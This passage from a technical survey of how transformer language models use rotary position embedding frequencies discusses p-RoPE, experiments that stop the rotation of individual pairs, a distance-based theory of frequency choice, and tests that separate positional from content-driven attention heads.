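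### Stopping the rotation in a finished model

A model trained with p-RoPE can adapt to its unrotated pairs, so its success shows that slow rotation is unnecessary but leaves open whether ordinary RoPE models use it. Oka and colleagues tested this more directly by stopping the slowest rotations in trained models, without retraining, and measuring perplexity on 4,096-token texts from Wikipedia. For the case where the slowest 25% of pairs are stopped, the last column of the table gives the angle the fastest of them would have turned over such a text.

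| Model | Full RoPE | Slowest 10% stopped | Slowest 25% stopped | Slowest 50% stopped | Lost rotation at 25% (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 2.52 | 2.70 | 81.66 | over 100 | 4.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.54 | 2.58 | over 100 | over 100 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 84.50 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.22 | 6.22 | 6.22 | 7.46 | 0.1 |
| Phi-3 Small | 2.84 | 46.11 | 46.36 | over 100 | 0.1 |

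Removing rotation from the slowest 25% of pairs does not harm Llama 3 or Qwen3, because those pairs hardly turn over 4,096 tokens. In Gemma and Llama 2, the same fraction includes pairs that turn by more than half a circle, and both models break down. Phi-3 is an exception, which Oka and colleagues attribute to its unusual alternation between dense and sparse attention.

Gemma's slowest 10% of pairs includes pair 119. Stopping the rotation of all 13 pairs in this group raises perplexity by 7%. This modest loss fits the calculation for the BOS channel, where rotation helped but the sign did not depend on it. The breakdown at 25% comes from also stopping pairs 97 to 115, which have wavelengths between about 6,300 and 23,000 tokens. Gemma evidently relies on the rotation of these pairs, even though it is slow.

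### Leaving the fastest quarter unrotated

The reversed version of 0.75-RoPE stops the fastest quarter of the pairs, which a previous-token head should need most, yet it performed almost as well as full RoPE. Its perplexity on Wikipedia was 4.4592, against 4.4627 for full RoPE. The difference in loss is only 0.0008, so the two are best treated as equal on that dataset. On FlanV2, the reversed version was 0.4% worse than full RoPE. It was also 0.4% worse than 0.75-RoPE on both datasets, which supports the choice to stop the slowest pairs.

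The mathematics of the previous-token peak allows this, at a cost. Gemma 2B has 128 pairs per head, like Gemma 7B, and its fastest remaining pair would be pair 33, at 0.1 radians per token. With equal amplitude $A$ in every pair, the previous token leads its neighbours by 3.57$A$ under full RoPE. Pairs 33 to 128 supply only

$$A\sum_{\ell=33}^{128}\big(1-\cos\omega_\ell\big) \approx 0.037\,A$$

A head would need about 96 times the amplitude to restore the lead. Amplitude is the product of two lengths, so the arrows in both query and key would have to be about ten times longer. For a weight of 99.3%, each would need a length of roughly 49 instead of 5. The peak would then be just as sharp next to the target, since the token two places away trails the target by about four times as much as the nearest neighbour does.

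Nobody has reported whether the reversed model does this, and Barbero and colleagues don't show its norms or attention maps. Its heads might instead spread their attention over the last few tokens, or use positional information from earlier layers. Any of these would mean that a model can predict text well without the fastest pairs, even if Gemma 7B uses them.

The result for 0.25-RoPE is harder to explain if fast pairs handle position and slow pairs handle content. This version keeps the fastest quarter of the pairs rotating and stops the rest, and its perplexity is 1.5% worse than full RoPE's on Wikipedia and 1.1% worse on FlanV2. Stopping only the slowest quarter does no harm, so the loss must come from stopping the pairs in between, which have wavelengths from 63 to about 5,800 tokens. In this experiment, the rotation of these middle pairs mattered more than the rotation of the fastest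 quarter.

### From p-RoPE to Gemma 4

Some models left part of each query and key unrotated before p-RoPE. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that partial rotation had already proved useful in GPT-NeoX-20B and DeepSeek-V2, open models from 2022 and 2024. p-RoPE differs in which frequencies remain. According to *gemma4 rope*, the documentation for part of vLLM, a program that runs language models, ordinary partial RoPE spreads its rotated pairs over the whole range of frequencies, so some still turn slowly. The "proportional" version in Gemma 4 keeps the original spacing and stops where the unrotated pairs begin.

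Google adopted p-RoPE in Gemma 4, its 2026 family of open models. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the global layers, which can attend to the whole text, use $p = 0.25$ and a base of 1,000,000. The local layers, which attend only to a window of recent tokens, use ordinary RoPE with a base of 10,000. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* lists 10 global layers and 50 local ones in the 31-billion-parameter model, with a local window of 1,024 tokens.

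These settings stop far more rotation than the version that did best in Gemma 2B. At $p = 0.25$ and a base of 1,000,000, the rotated pairs in the global layers have wavelengths from 6 to about 200 tokens, and the slower pairs don't rotate. Applying $p = 0.25$ to every layer of Gemma 2B made predictions worse. Gemma 4 keeps full RoPE in its local layers to handle nearby positions, which leaves the global layers freer to match distant content.

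Rotating only some of the coordinates was also meant to save memory. A model normally stores a key and a value for every earlier token, but most Gemma 4 models reuse the keys of their global layers as values. The rotated coordinates still differ between key and value, so the model stores those twice. With a quarter of the coordinates rotated, it stores 1.25 vectors instead of 2, which matches the 37.5% saving Google DeepMind reports.

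Other recent work rotates fewer pairs. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* proposes fast rotation for only some coordinates, so that a model can handle inputs longer than those it was trained on. It tests this in models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) found that rotating as little as 10% of the coordinates can match full RoPE's final loss, depending on the architecture and the length of the text. Much smaller fractions slowed training and sometimes caused sudden jumps in the loss.

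## Frequency use explained by distance

*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, July 2026) argues that training selects the frequencies that suit the distances over which the data contain useful information. On this account, a previous-token head uses fast pairs because its target is close, while a head that needs something from a page earlier uses slow pairs. The paper rejects the view that fast pairs handle position and slow pairs handle content, arguing that a slow pair also makes the logit depend on distance, only more gradually.

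### Resolution and range

The theory starts from positional contrast, $1-\cos(\omega m)$, which measures how well a pair with frequency $\omega$ separates a token $m$ places back from one at distance zero. Two properties of a pair follow from it:

- Its resolution is the shortest distance at which the contrast reaches a chosen threshold $\tau$, which is $\arccos(1-\tau)/\omega$. With a threshold of 0.5, this is about one token for pair 1 and 105 tokens for Gemma's pair 65.
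- Its unambiguous range, which the paper calls its field, is $\pi/\omega$. The contrast rises for half a turn and then falls, so beyond this range two different distances give the same value. The range is 3.1 tokens for pair 1 and 314 for pair 65.

A pair that turns twice as fast therefore has twice as fine a resolution and half the range.

Now suppose that the useful information lies at distances of up to $W$ tokens, and let $P$ describe how it is spread over those distances. The average contrast is

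$$U(\omega) = \int_0^W \big(1-\cos(\omega m)\big)\,dP(m), \qquad U'(\omega) = \int_0^W m\,\sin(\omega m)\,dP(m)$$

As long as $\omega W \le \pi$, every angle $\omega m$ lies between 0 and π, where the sine is never negative, so $U$ rises with frequency. Among the pairs whose range covers $W$, the fastest is therefore the best:

$$\omega^* = \frac{\pi}{W}$$

The wavelength of this pair is $2W$. For information spread over 100 tokens, the optimum is about 0.031 radians per token.

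The π in this result comes from requiring the range to cover $W$, which Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie assume rather than derive. Without that requirement, a faster pair can have a higher average contrast. If the usefulness of information fades linearly to zero at distance $W$, the average contrast is 0.59 at $\omega = \pi/W$ and 1 at $2\pi/W$. The theory therefore depends on training avoiding ambiguous pairs, even though a head can combine several pairs to resolve the ambiguity.

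### The previous token and more distant targets

For a previous-token head, $W = 1$ and the optimum is π radians per token, which is faster than any RoPE pair turns. The contrast rises all the way up to the optimum, so the best available pair is pair 1, at one radian per token. The paper's example is a list in which a label follows each item. Linking a label to its item requires information from one place back, so the theory predicts fast pairs however long the list is. Both accounts make the same prediction for previous-token heads, so the long fast pairs in Gemma's head 8 don't favor either account.

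The theory's calculation includes only distances at which there is useful information, so it leaves out the tokens that a head must reject. A pair turning π radians per token would separate neighbours with a contrast of 2, compared with 0.46 for pair 1, but it would peak again at every second token. The theory can explain why pair 1 matters most in a previous-token head, but not why the head also needs slower pairs to suppress near-repeats.

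Exact targets further back are a bigger problem for the theory. If each label came $g$ places after its item, Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie would expect frequencies of around $1/g$. With $g = 500$, the optimum is 0.0063 radians per token. At that frequency, a wave that peaks at distance 500 drops by only 0.002% of its amplitude at 499 and 501, far too little to pick out one exact token. The theory doesn't account for this because it compares every distance with zero, not with neighbouring distances. It suits a head that needs something from anywhere in the last 500 tokens.

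In *AdaRoPE*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with one layer and one head to report whether a marked token lay inside a window at a fixed place in the sequence. As they widened the window from 1 token to 32, 128 and 512, which lowered the precision required, the main contributions moved from fast pairs to slow ones. In a version with only four pairs, the model relied mostly on the second pair for a 32-token window. That pair turns 0.1 radians per token at the usual base of 10,000, close to the predicted optimum of π/32, or about 0.098.

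They also prove a bound on the mean frequency, weighting each pair by its amplitude. If attention has to drop from nearly all to nearly nothing within $e$ tokens of the window's edge, then

$$\frac{\sum_\ell A_\ell\,\omega_\ell}{\sum_\ell A_\ell} \;\ge\; \frac{C}{e+1}$$

where $C$ does not depend on where the window is. Sharp edges therefore require fast pairs at any distance. The theorem has an upper bound too, $\pi/(W+1)$, but this gains an extra constant as soon as any pair turns faster than that. In standard RoPE, pair 1 does so for every window of three tokens or more. The claim that wide windows favour slow pairs therefore rests on the experiment, not on the theorem.

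### Energy as a measure of frequency use

To compare the theory with trained models, Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie measure each pair's energy, the average of its squared amplitude over texts and pairs of tokens:

$$E_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[A_\ell^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\|q_i^{(\ell)}\|^2\,\|k_j^{(\ell)}\|^2\Big]$$

This avoids the problem with plotting queries and keys separately. But squaring exaggerates differences, so a pair with ten times the amplitude has a hundred times the energy. Energy also doesn't measure whether a contribution varies between tokens, so a slow pair that adds the same large amount to every logit has high energy but no effect on the attention weights.

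In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the energy is nearly uniform across pairs before training. After training, most of it lies in a limited range of slow pairs, with much the same distribution for general instructions and school mathematics problems. Llama-2 7B shows the same pattern after training. The comparison with the untrained model rules out the architecture alone as the cause. It does not favour either account, because a trained model would rely heavily on slow pairs under both accounts, and averaging over heads obscures the few that track the previous token.

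### Blocks of noisy numbers

The most direct test of the formula uses artificial sequences of 4,096 numbers divided into blocks. Each block has a hidden value of +1 or −1, and every number in the block is that value plus random noise with a standard deviation of one. At each position, a small model with two attention layers must output the number 16 places back. The researchers varied only the block length, from 32 to 2,048. Two numbers are correlated only if they share a block, so $W$ equals the block length $B$.

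The energy-weighted geometric mean of the second layer's frequencies was best fit by $3.02/B$, where $B$ is the block length. This is within 4% of the predicted $\pi/B$. If energy were uniform across frequencies, the mean would be about 0.01 radians per token at every block length. The fitted values instead fall from 0.094 to 0.0015 as blocks get longer, so training must have shifted the mean frequency.

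It is less clear what the models learned. The right answer is always exactly 16 places back, so a head that located it would need the same fast pairs at every block length. Block length matters only if a model instead estimates the block's hidden value from nearby numbers, which accounts for half of the variance. Training lasted only 200 steps, and the paper does not report the models' accuracy. The result probably describes models that average over a block, for which slow pairs are suitable, rather than models that locate a token.

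A second test used generated word problems, such as ones where the number of leopards in one enclosure depends on the number of giraffes in another. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie trained three 12-layer models on about 1.2 billion tokens each, with problems of 2, 5 or 10 operations. Problems with more operations are longer, and their solutions depend statistically on text farther back in the problem. As predicted, models trained on problems with more operations used lower frequencies across the layers.

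This test checks only the direction of the shift, which the rival account also predicts. A problem with ten operations has more named quantities to look up than one with two, so a model that matches names with slow pairs would also use those pairs more on the longer problem.

### Slowing every pair at once

Position interpolation, a method for extending a model's context, divides every frequency by the same factor $\alpha$. The theory predicts that each pair's range then grows, and its resolution becomes coarser, by a factor of $\alpha$. In the ideal construction of a positional head, the phases don't change, so a peak at distance $r$ moves to $\alpha r$. With $\alpha = 2$, a previous-token head would attend to the token two places back.

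Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie observed such a shift in a small model trained on lists of eight items, where the answer always matched the fifth item. On lists of 16, the model still attended at the same distance as before. When they halved the frequencies, its attention moved towards the middle of the list.

Lowering the rotary frequencies hurts performance on tasks that need exact alignment. On strings of arithmetic problems, Llama-2 7B's perplexity over the first 2,048 tokens rose from 2.09 to 5.26 when the frequencies were halved and to 18.37 when they were quartered. Llama 3.1's rescaling avoids much of this risk by leaving the fast pairs unchanged.

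### Where the high-norm band falls

Oka and colleagues place the band of long slow pairs where the cosine varies most over a training text of length $L$. With $x = \omega L$, the variance is

$$V(x) = \frac12 + \frac{\sin 2x}{4x} - \Big(\frac{\sin x}{x}\Big)^2$$

which peaks at $x \approx 3.66$. (If they allow any mixture of sine and cosine, the peak moves to 4.49.) The distance theory gives a similar value, $x = \pi$, for dependencies as long as the whole text. The table compares their prediction with the average band they measured. The last column gives the angle through which a pair at the measured position turns over the training length.

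| Model | Base | Training length | Predicted pair | Measured pair | Turn (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 10,000 | 8,192 | 108 of 128 | 117.7 | 1.85 |
| Llama 2 7B | 10,000 | 4,096 | 50 of 64 | 54.5 | 1.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | 500,000 | 8,192 | 39 of 64 | 44.4 | 1.11 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,000,000 | 40,960 | 44 of 64 | 52.0 | 0.67 |
| Phi-3 Small | 1,000,000 | 8,192 | 37 of 64 | 37.7 | 2.99 |

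The formula predicts the order of the models almost correctly, but the band is slower than predicted in every model, by a factor of more than five in Qwen3.

These measurements fit the distance theory poorly. No dependency in training can be longer than the training text, so the optimal pair should turn at least π radians over that length. All five averages are below π, most of them well below. The content account does not explain the position either, because each model has even slower pairs that would disturb a match less.

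Oka and colleagues also trained small models with different bases and training lengths. The table gives the average position of the band among 64 pairs, with the value from their formula in brackets.

| Base | Trained on 512 tokens | Trained on 1,024 | Trained on 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to training length | 60.5 (51) | 60.3 (52) | 60.5 (53) |
| 10,000 | 30.1 (34) | 46.1 (39) | 52.1 (44) |
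| 500,000 | 17.0 (24) | 18.3 (27) | 16.6 (31) |
| 1,000,000 | 15.4 (23) | 11.1 (26) | 11.6 (29) |

The paper checks its formula only against the first row, and lists a prediction of 59 for all three lengths, which is not what the formula gives. Across the table, the formula misses by between 4 and 18 pairs. (The averages are all multiples of an eighth, so they probably cover the eight heads of a single layer, where one unusual head can shift the result considerably.)

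Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie cite this study as evidence that longer training texts move the band towards slower pairs, but the effect seems to depend on the base. Longer texts do move the band that way with a base of 10,000. With a base of 500,000 there is no clear trend, and with 1,000,000 the band is at faster pairs for the two longer lengths than for the shortest. A theory based on the data alone would not predict such a dependence.

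Positional heads were less sensitive to the base. They appeared with a base of 10,000 and with a base of 512, the training length, and raising the base from 512 to 1,024 after training hardly changed them. This is expected if they depend on the fastest pairs, because pair 1 turns one radian per token at any base.

A slow band is also weak evidence of what a particular head does. In Llama 3's first layer, Oka and colleagues found the band in the queries of all 32 heads, at almost the same place. One of them is L0H2, the previous-token head that lost about 80% of its slash score when Cheng and colleagues stopped six fast pairs from rotating.

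### A dip in the middle of the text

*Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most of the unusually long pairs rotate too slowly to complete a full turn within the context. As distance increases, the contribution of these pairs tends to follow a U shape that starts high, falls in the middle, and often ends below where it began.

Gemma's pair 119, which separates BOS from all other tokens, lowers the logits of ordinary tokens most at middle distances. It treats ordinary tokens alike, so it cannot be matching content among them. In this pair, slow rotation encodes position, as Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie claim, although the pair rotates more slowly than their formula allows.

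### Letting the model choose its frequencies

Letting training set the frequencies should show which frequencies are useful to the model. In the models of Karypis and colleagues, where all layers and heads share one set of learned frequencies, the slowest pairs almost stopped rotating, as the content account predicts. The fastest pairs sped up slightly, which fits the distance theory, where the best frequency for the previous token is above one radian per token, but they stayed far below π.

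Across four model sizes and three training lengths, the one strongly positional pair rotated by 2.71 to 3.09 radians over the training length, close to the π that the distance theory gives for $W = L$. Removing this pair raised the loss by 0.762, more than doubling perplexity, while removing any other pair raised the loss by at most 0.069. Models with fixed frequencies had no strongly positional pair and spread a weaker positional signal over several pairs.

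The match with π may have another cause. The theory's reason for this frequency is that contrast then rises steadily across the whole text. The learned pair's contribution is instead near zero for the closest tokens, lowest around the middle of the training length and near zero again at its end, following the negative half of a wave. It therefore treats very near and very distant tokens much alike. A half-turn is the longest stretch over which a wave keeps the same sign, so the model may have learned the slowest penalty that returns to zero by the end of the text. Beyond the training length the contribution becomes positive, and without a correction these models do worse on longer texts than ordinary RoPE models.

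Wang and colleagues let each head learn its own frequencies. One head that relied on fast pairs learned still faster ones, and one that relied on slow pairs learned slower ones. Deeper layers generally learned lower frequencies. These results would be expected if heads need different degrees of precision, but the benefit of separate frequencies is uncertain. In a model with 430 million parameters, the full method, which also learns how sharply each head attends, lowered the loss from 2.692 to 2.663. Separate frequencies without learned sharpness gave 2.683, only slightly better than the 2.685 from learned sharpness with shared frequencies. Karypis and colleagues found no gain from giving each head separate frequencies.

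### Tasks that would separate the two accounts

Most heads studied so far either find a nearby position or match content far away, and for these the accounts agree. They disagree about exact positions far away and about content nearby:

| Task | Fast pairs for position, slow for content | Frequency set by distance |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the previous token | Fast | Fast |
| Copy the token exactly 500 places back | Fast | Slow |
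| Find a matching token among the last four | Slow | Fast |
| Find a matching token anywhere in 4,000 | Slow | Slow |

Evidence on the two middle tasks suggests that neither account is quite right. The arithmetic of the peak favours fast pairs for attending to the exact position 500 places back. For nearby content, the closest example is Gemma's apostrophe head, which seems to recognise its character mainly in fast pairs. A better rule may be that a head needs faster pairs when it must be more precise, that is, when its attention must change more sharply from one distance to the next. This rule also fits the window experiment by Wang and colleagues.

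An experiment could train small models on the four tasks until they solve them, using random tokens so that averaging over neighbours gives no partial credit. Removing each pair's contribution and, separately, stopping only its rotation would then test the pair's role better than measuring its energy. If a pair matches content, only removal should hurt performance. If it encodes coarse position, both changes should. Shi and colleagues made this comparison in Gemma 7B and found slow pairs of both kinds.

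Nobody controls what each head has to do in a released model, so making the same comparison there requires identifying positional heads without looking at their frequencies. One way is to shuffle the tokens and check whether the attention pattern stays in place.

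## Telling position-driven from content-driven attention

In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) base two definitions on this shuffling test and use them to score the heads of five small language models, first as a whole and then one rotary pair at a time. Slow pairs followed content, as Barbero and colleagues suspected. But the fastest pairs seemed to spread attention almost evenly, which is hard to reconcile with the long fast pairs in Gemma 7B's previous-token head. This is probably because the test could not detect attention to the previous token.

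### Swapping two words

The definitions apply to one query at a time. Take "The cat sat down", with "down" as the query, and let $L(k,j)$ be the logit that word $k$ would get if it stood at position $j$. In the original text, the word at position $j$ has the logit $L(j,j)$. For all positions before the query, the two kinds of head satisfy

$$\text{positional: } L(k,j) = L(j,j) \qquad\qquad \text{content-driven: } L(k,j) = L(k,k)$$

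When the words trade places, a positional head's logits stay where they are, while a content-driven head's logits move with the words. The table shows what happens when "The" and "sat" swap:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | The | cat | sat |
| Logits of both heads | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Text after the swap | sat | cat | The |
| Logits of the positional head | 0 | 1 | 5 |
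| Logits of the content-driven head | 5 | 1 | 0 |

On the original text, the two heads have identical logits, so a single attention map cannot tell them apart.

A NoPE head is content-driven on every input because its logits don't depend on position. A RoPE head with constant keys is positional even if its queries vary, so the definition covers more than previous-token heads. A head that attends one place back from some words and five places back from others is still positional, because the definition involves reordering only the earlier tokens. Gemma's apostrophe head meets neither definition because it depends on a particular character being in a particular place.

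### Why a focused head cannot be both

The values $L(k,j)$ form a grid with a row for each word and a column for each position. Every column is constant in a positional head, and every row is constant in a content-driven head. If a head is both, the whole grid is constant and every earlier token has the same logit.

The exclusion theorem extends this to heads that meet the definitions only approximately. If $\lambda$ stands for the logits of the earlier tokens in the original text, then

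$$\mathrm{Var}(\lambda) \;\le\; \underset{k,j}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\big(L(k,j)-L(j,j)\big)^2 \;+\; \underset{k,j}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\big(L(k,j)-L(k,k)\big)^2$$

The first term on the right is zero for a positional head, and the second is zero for a content-driven head. If both terms are small, the logits must be nearly equal.

The proof compares two randomly chosen words of the original text, $j$ and $k$. The variance is half the average squared difference between their logits, $L(j,j)$ and $L(k,k)$. We can get from $L(j,j)$ to $L(k,k)$ by replacing the word at position $j$ with word $k$, then moving word $k$ back to its own position. The first step changes the logit by a difference that appears in the first term, and the second step by a difference that appears in the second term. The inequality follows because the square of a sum of two numbers is at most twice the sum of their squares.

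In the example, the logits 0, 1 and 5 have a variance of 4.67. For the positional head, the first term is 0 and the second is 9.33.

The theorem leaves out the query's own token, so a diagonal head that gives every earlier token the same low logit would count as both positional and content-driven, even though nearly all of its attention is on the query's own token.

### Names and colours

Trained heads rarely meet either definition exactly, so Urrutia and colleagues measure how close they come. Their prompts contain 256 lines such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person's favourite colour. Each prompt ends just before the answer, and the researchers measure attention only from its last token.

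Each line is a block. Let $d_i$ and $d_j$ be the average attention weights on two blocks, and $d'_i$ and $d'_j$ the averages at the same two places after the blocks have traded places. The scores for this swap are

$$s_{\text{pos}} = \cos\big((d'_i, d'_j),\,(d_i, d_j)\big) \qquad\qquad s_{\text{con}} = \cos\big((d'_i, d'_j),\,(d_j, d_i)\big)$$

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The researchers swapped blocks from a set of nine spread evenly over the prompt. They then averaged the scores, giving more weight to swaps between blocks with very different amounts of attention.

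These cosines can both be fairly high even when attention is far from uniform. If a perfectly positional head gives one block twice as much attention as the other, its positional score is 1, but its content-driven score is still 0.8. The content-driven score falls to about 0.2 only when the ratio reaches ten to one.

The scores also don't measure how much attention falls outside the blocks. A head that puts 99% of its weight on BOS and spreads the rest evenly would score highly on both.

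In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers of 8 heads, early heads tend to be positional and late ones content-driven. But the balance depends on the question, so a label based on one question may not hold for another. Urrutia and colleagues report that the heads average 0.50 on the positional score and 0.70 on the content-driven score when the question concerns the first line. When it concerns the last line, the averages are 0.77 and 0.47.

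The definitions involve reordering a head's input vectors without changing them, but the experiment appears to reorder the prompt itself. In deeper layers, moving a line of the prompt can change the vectors as well as their order, so the score can reflect the layers below the head as well as the head itself.

### One rotary pair at a time

Because the logit is a sum over rotary pairs, the researchers could treat each pair as a separate head. They applied the softmax to that pair's contribution alone and computed the same two scores. The table shows three pairs from the first head in layer 12 of Gemma 2. The fourth column is based on an assumed six tokens per line, or 1,536 tokens in all.

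| Pair | Frequency (radians per token) | Wavelength (tokens) | Turns over the 256 lines | Positional score | Content-driven score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.3 | 244 | 0.60 to 0.99 | 0.95 to 1.00 |
| 84 | 0.0025 | 2,500 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 128 | 0.00011 | 58,000 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Each row covers four swaps. The three rows are not quite comparable, because the swaps involve the last line for pair 1, the 128th line for pair 84, and the first line for pair 128.

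Urrutia and colleagues (ICLR 2026) report the same strong link between behaviour and frequency in all heads. They plot every head for Gemma 2. For the other four models, two sizes each of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2, they plot the individual pairs of only six heads per model, although the larger Llama model has 672 heads.

The result for the slowest pairs follows almost entirely from how little they rotate. Pair 128 turns by 0.17 radians over all 256 lines, so it behaves much like a NoPE pair, which is content-driven by definition. It would get nearly the same score in most heads, however the model had learned to use it.

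The positional scores of the middle pairs are more informative, but the prompt raises them. Every line contains the same words apart from the name and the colour, so a swap leaves most of a block's tokens unchanged, and the keys look more constant than they would on ordinary text.

These "moderately fast" pairs are also very slow by the standards of a previous-token head. Pair 84 has a wavelength of about 2,500 tokens, so it can distinguish the beginning of the prompt from the middle but barely changes between neighbouring tokens. Its frequency is close to the 0.0020 that Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie's distance theory gives for information spread over 1,536 tokens. The researchers picked this pair as an illustration, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

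A pair's score also doesn't measure how much the pair matters to its head. In the layer-12 head, most of the length is in the slowest pairs, and some is spread over the middle ones. Urrutia and colleagues use this to explain why the whole head scores fairly high on both measures.

### Six tokens to a block

Pair 1 scores highly on both measures in most swaps, so its attention must be nearly the same from block to block, though it could still vary from token to token. Each line of the template in the appendix has six tokens if the name and the colour are one token each: the name, "likes", "the", "color", the colour and a line break. Pair 1 completes a turn in 6.3 tokens, so averaging over a block covers almost one full wave, and most of the wave cancels.

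If pair 1 has an amplitude of 4 and all the keys are equal, the token nearest a crest gets almost 3,000 times the weight of the one nearest a trough. But the average weights of six-token blocks differ by at most about 42%. The positional score would be 1 and the content-driven score at least 0.94, much like the scores in the table. A plot of the attention weights would not reveal the pattern either, because none of the 1,536 tokens would get more than about 0.3% of the weight.

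This explanation is an inference from the template, and Urrutia and colleagues do not discuss it. A simpler possibility is that the fast pairs have almost no amplitude, which makes a pair spread its attention evenly. Fast pairs are short in most heads, and this may well be true of the layer-12 head, whose length is mostly in slow pairs. The block scores cannot distinguish a pair that does nothing from one that changes sharply from token to token.

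One swap in the table fits neither explanation. Its positional score is 0.60 and its content-driven score is 1.00. One block received three times as much attention as the other and kept it after moving, so Pair 1's attention depended on content in that swap.

Measuring from the last token alone can also miss previous-token heads. The last token is "color", and the one before it is "the", which belongs to the unfinished answer. The nearest of the 256 lines is roughly twenty tokens back. A perfect previous-token head would put nearly all its weight on "the", so its scores would depend on how it spread the tiny remainder over the blocks. The random-token test by Cheng and colleagues avoids this problem by measuring the weight on the previous token at nearly every position.

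The experiment tests whether a head can distinguish regions of a long prompt, which the fastest pairs would be poorly suited to do. It therefore provides little evidence about whether models use fast pairs to build previous-token heads.

### Single tokens instead of blocks

A follow-up by the same group, *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. They trained a 12-layer model with one head per layer on sequences of 17 tokens, and scored swaps of single tokens. In the number task, the last token gives the number of places to count back. If the token there is another number, the model has to count back again from there, up to four times in all, until it reaches a letter. The letter task has the same chain of steps, but each token names the letter to look for next.

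The first four layers of the number model used an average frequency of 0.87 to 1 radian per token, which corresponds to pairs 1 and 2 of 64. In the letter model, the average was 0.087 in the first layer and between 0.003 and 0.012 in the others. So the model used the fastest pairs when it had to pick out exact positions a few tokens away. From the sixth layer on, the number model also used slow pairs, around 0.005 radians per token. The later layers mainly carry the answer forward, attending by content.

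Urrutia and colleagues give a construction that shows how a head can count back a variable number of places using a single pair. It resembles the construction by Barbero and colleagues, except that the query's angle varies with the number in its token, which sets how far back attention peaks. In the second layer of the trained model, the keys and queries in the dominant pair are arranged similarly.

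The positional solution generalised poorly to longer inputs. When the researchers added unneeded letters, the letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to 850 tokens, while the number model hardly generalised at all. Their theory predicts a gap of this kind. For a single pair with an amplitude of 1, they prove that the target's lead over its closest rival is at most $2\pi^2/n^2$ in a text of $n$ tokens. This bound is 0.068 at 17 tokens and 0.002 at 100. The trained model has 64 pairs, so the bound does not apply to it directly.

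*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports similar evidence from larger models. It computes from the weights how strongly a head's rotary pairs favour one direction along the text. The correlation between this measure and previous-token attention is 0.42 to 0.53 across two Pythia models and a Llama model. The directional part is concentrated in fast pairs, with a correlation of 0.68 in Llama.

### One layer, one head, one frequency

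None of the scores shows that a head needs particular frequencies. To test this, Urrutia and colleagues trained models with one layer, one head and one rotary pair, varying only the pair's frequency. Each input had 32 tokens followed by a query. In the index task, the query is a number and the model must return the symbol at that position. In the retrieval task, the query is a symbol and the model must return the number attached to it.

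A content-driven head provably cannot solve the index task. Swapping the requested symbol with a different one changes the right answer, but the head's output stays the same because its attention follows the symbols. A positional head fails at retrieval because a swap changes its output but not the right answer. The proof for retrieval assumes that the head passes tokens on without further processing, since a feed-forward network after the head could recover the answer in artificial cases.

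The two tasks also put opposite limits on the frequency. In the ideal solution to the index task, the logit at position $i$ for a requested position $j$ is $\cos(\theta(j-i))$, where $\theta$ is the frequency. If $\theta$ is too low, neighbouring positions are hard to separate. At $\pi/33$, or 0.095 radians per token, the target's logit exceeds its neighbours' by 0.0045 times the amplitude. At a hundredth of that frequency, this gap is 10,000 times smaller. If $\theta$ is too high, the cosine returns close to its peak at another position in the text.

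Retrieval needs a low frequency. The ideal solution places the 16 symbols evenly around a circle, 0.39 radians apart. If the rotary pair turns by more than that over the 32 tokens, the matching symbol at an unfavorable position can score lower than a wrong symbol at a favorable one. By this calculation, the frequency should stay below about 0.012 radians per token.

As expected, the trained models with low frequencies failed at the index task, and those with high frequencies failed at retrieval. On the index task, models with too low a frequency did worst when the answer was in the middle of the text, because a target there has close competitors on both sides. On retrieval, models with too high a frequency did worst near the ends, because the ideal query is centred on the middle of the text and rotation therefore shifts the matches at the ends the most.

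This is causal evidence, but only for small models and a limited range of frequencies. The ten frequencies ran from zero to $2\pi/33$, or 0.19 radians per token, which is about the speed of pair 9 in Llama 3. The eight faster pairs, which supply 96% of the previous token's lead in the equal-amplitude example, lie outside this range. The index task is also easier than the formal previous-token pattern, because the right token needs only the highest weight, not a weight close to one.

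### A second frequency for the mixed task

The partial induction task requires both kinds of attention. The query symbol appears twice, each time with a different number, and the model must return the later of the two. Given "a4 b2 c5 b1 d3" and the query "b", the answer is "b1". A content-driven head cannot solve this because its output would not change if the two copies of "b" traded places, and a positional head cannot solve it because it cannot find "b".

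Urrutia and colleagues prove that one head with two rotary pairs is enough, even if one of the pairs does not rotate. If $u_s$ and $u_t$ are the arrows for the query's symbol and an earlier token's symbol, the logit of that token at a distance of $m$ is

$$u_s \cdot u_t + \cos(\theta_2\, m)$$

The unrotated pair supplies the first term, which with 16 symbols is 1 for a match and at most 0.92 for any other symbol. The second term falls slowly with distance, so it favours the later of two matches. If it fell by more than the 0.08 difference over the whole text, a recent wrong symbol could score higher than a distant match. For 33 tokens, this again limits the frequency to about 0.012 radians per token.

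In the experiments, models with one frequency could not solve the task, but models with two frequencies could if one was zero and the other was not too high.

In the construction, the pair that handles position has a wavelength of more than 500 tokens. It can be this slow because it only has to rank two copies by recency.

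## Finding positional computation in a Llama-class model

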